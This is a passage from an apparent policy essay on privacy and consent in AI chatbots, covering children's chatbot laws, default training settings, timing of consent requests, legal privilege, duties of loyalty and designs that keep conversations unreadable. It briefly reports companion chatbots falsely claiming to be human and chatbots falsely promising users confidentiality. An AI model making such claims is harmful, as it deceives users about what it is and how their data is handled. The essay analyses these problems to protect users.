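It is unclear whether a company could describe training a new model as "maintaining" the service. Children and parents can't sue under this law for breaches of its data rules. Only public prosecutors can enforce those rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation.

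The notice about parents addresses this dilemma. A child who knows that a parent may get an alert might hide suicidal thoughts, but a child who confides in a chatbot and finds out about the alert afterwards might never confide in anyone again. Researchers could compare conversations before and after July 2027 to see how the notice affects what children disclose.

New York's new law for minors also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars chatbots that pretend to be human and requires companies to delete age data after checking a user's age, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, interprets the law as also restricting how a chatbot uses something a child confided the day before. That would address the timing problem by limiting how a disclosure can be used afterwards, whatever the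 child or parent agreed to earlier.

### Default settings

Adults depend more on the settings that companies choose. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google used consumer conversations to improve their models unless people changed a setting. Anthropic asked Claude users to decide, but showed them a switch already set to "on". In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise advertising in most countries, with no way to opt out. Meta said it would exclude subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Companies revise these settings often.

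All four companies allowed human reviewers to read some conversations. In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* warned users of ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants about this, which suggests that the practice still seemed surprising.

When data collection is on by default, a company gets data from everyone who never opens the settings menu and cannot tell which of them would have agreed. It would get less data if collection were off by default, but mostly from people who had made a decision. Companies have an interest in collecting more data, which is a reason to doubt that an "on" default reflects what users want.

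### Asking users at a better time

An assistant could show a notice when a sensitive subject comes up. To do so, it would have to analyse the conversation for signs of illness or distress, and it would often be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a sensitive disclosure, and the assistant detects them as accurately as Mollaeefar and colleagues' software did in their check. It would then give

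100 × 0.69 = 69 useful warnings, and 900 × 0.14 = 126 needless ones

Almost two-thirds of the warnings would be needless, and people would soon learn to ignore them. This is consent fatigue, the habit of clicking through requests without reading them. A warning would also tend to arrive just after the person had said something sensitive. An animated assistant that read the warning aloud to someone in tears could seem cold, and anyone nearby would hear it.

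A button that deletes the last few minutes of conversation would be more useful than a warning, because users could press it after realising what they had said. The assistant could explain the button once at the start. In a structured interview, a short notice before the sensitive questions would still make sense, since the assistant would not have to detect sensitive content and the user would see the notice before answering.

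Separate consent for the camera, voice recordings, memory and training would let someone accept one feature without accepting everything else. Asking for all four at sign-up would encourage people to agree automatically. If all four start switched off, the assistant can ask for each one when the user first wants something that needs it, such as the camera for sign language recognition. A conversation never requires the user's data to be used for training, so the company would have to ask for that openly, as a favour.

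The best time to ask about training or human review is after a conversation, when the user knows what it contains. The company could exclude each conversation from both uses unless the user chose to contribute it. Most people wouldn't bother, and those who did would be unrepresentative, so the company would get less data and worse data. But it would have consent for each specific conversation it used, which no sign-up form can provide. Users who never contribute should not keep getting requests.

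Periodically asking people to renew their consent can also help if the request shows them what has been saved. A list of 14 saved items might include a note about a brother's cancer that the user had forgotten mentioning, which they would not learn from a request to agree to the terms again. Once or twice a year is probably enough, with another request whenever the company changes how it uses conversations or who owns them.

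Easy withdrawal of consent is worth having under any system, and an assistant that accepts consent by voice should accept withdrawal by voice too. But withdrawal has serious limits. Under the GDPR, it doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. Waiting a month or so before training on a conversation would give users time to change their minds while they could still keep it out of the model.

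### Stopping false promises

A ban on chatbots falsely telling users that their conversations are confidential would require nothing from users, so it wouldn't add to consent fatigue. These false promises are also the clearest case of a company's own product misleading users about privacy. General consumer protection law may already cover some of them, but a specific rule would be easier to enforce. Regulators could check compliance by asking an assistant "Is this private?" in many different ways and comparing its answers with the company's policy.

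Companies would find the ban hard to follow perfectly, because language models generate new sentences each time. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. One replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", and characters on Character.AI and Kindroid also claimed to be human, while Pi correctly said it was an AI. If chatbots get this question wrong, they will probably make mistakes about data storage too. A fair rule would require companies to test for false promises and fix them, with an exception for obvious fiction, such as a pirate character swearing to keep the location of treasure secret, because that doesn't mislead users about how their data is stored.

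The ban would leave many mistaken beliefs uncorrected. For example, people can wrongly believe that health privacy law covers chatbots even if no chatbot has told them so.

### Confidentiality without asking

Legal privilege would let users stop courts from forcing a company to reveal certain conversations, much as patients can with a psychotherapist. Part of what people already assume about their privacy would then be true. But privilege would not stop staff from reading chats, hackers from getting into them, or companies from using them for training or advertising. If it covered every assistant, it could also hide evidence of fraud or violence, so it would have to be limited to conversations in which people seek health advice or emotional support. The privilege should belong to the user, since a company could otherwise use it to conceal its own failures.

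A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using what it learns against the user's interests. It could stop a companion app from offering an expensive subscription just after a user mentions a divorce, even if the user had ticked a box allowing personalised offers. This suits people who can't foresee what they will say, because the duty applies to whatever they reveal. But the duty is vague. A reminder to renew might serve both the user and the company, and courts would need years to work out what the duty forbids. Until then, companies with shareholders to satisfy would interpret it narrowly.

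The most direct solution is to bar people from reading conversations, so that users are right to believe no one does. A company could run the assistant on the user's device, delete each conversation as soon as it ends, or encrypt stored conversations so that only the user can read them. An honest notice would then reassure users instead of frightening them into saying less. Independent auditors would have to check the company's promise, because users can't see who has access to a server.

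A company that can't read conversations will miss some dangerous behaviour by its assistant, and will have to find faults through testing, volunteers and reports that users choose to send. Automatic checks can still show a suicidal user a crisis line, but no employee could look at an ambiguous message and decide what to do. The ban on reading conversations would also need to cover automated uses, or the company could comply and still target advertisements at lonely people.

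In medicine, a clinician usually has to see the answers eventually, because they can't treat symptoms they don't know about. A virtual interviewer could let the patient talk in private, see a summary and then decide what to send to the clinician. No person would be watching during the interview, and the patient would know what they had said before consenting to share it. Some patients would send nothing, including a few who badly needed help. The clinic could ask them why, or offer to see them anyway, but it would have to accept that some would refuse.
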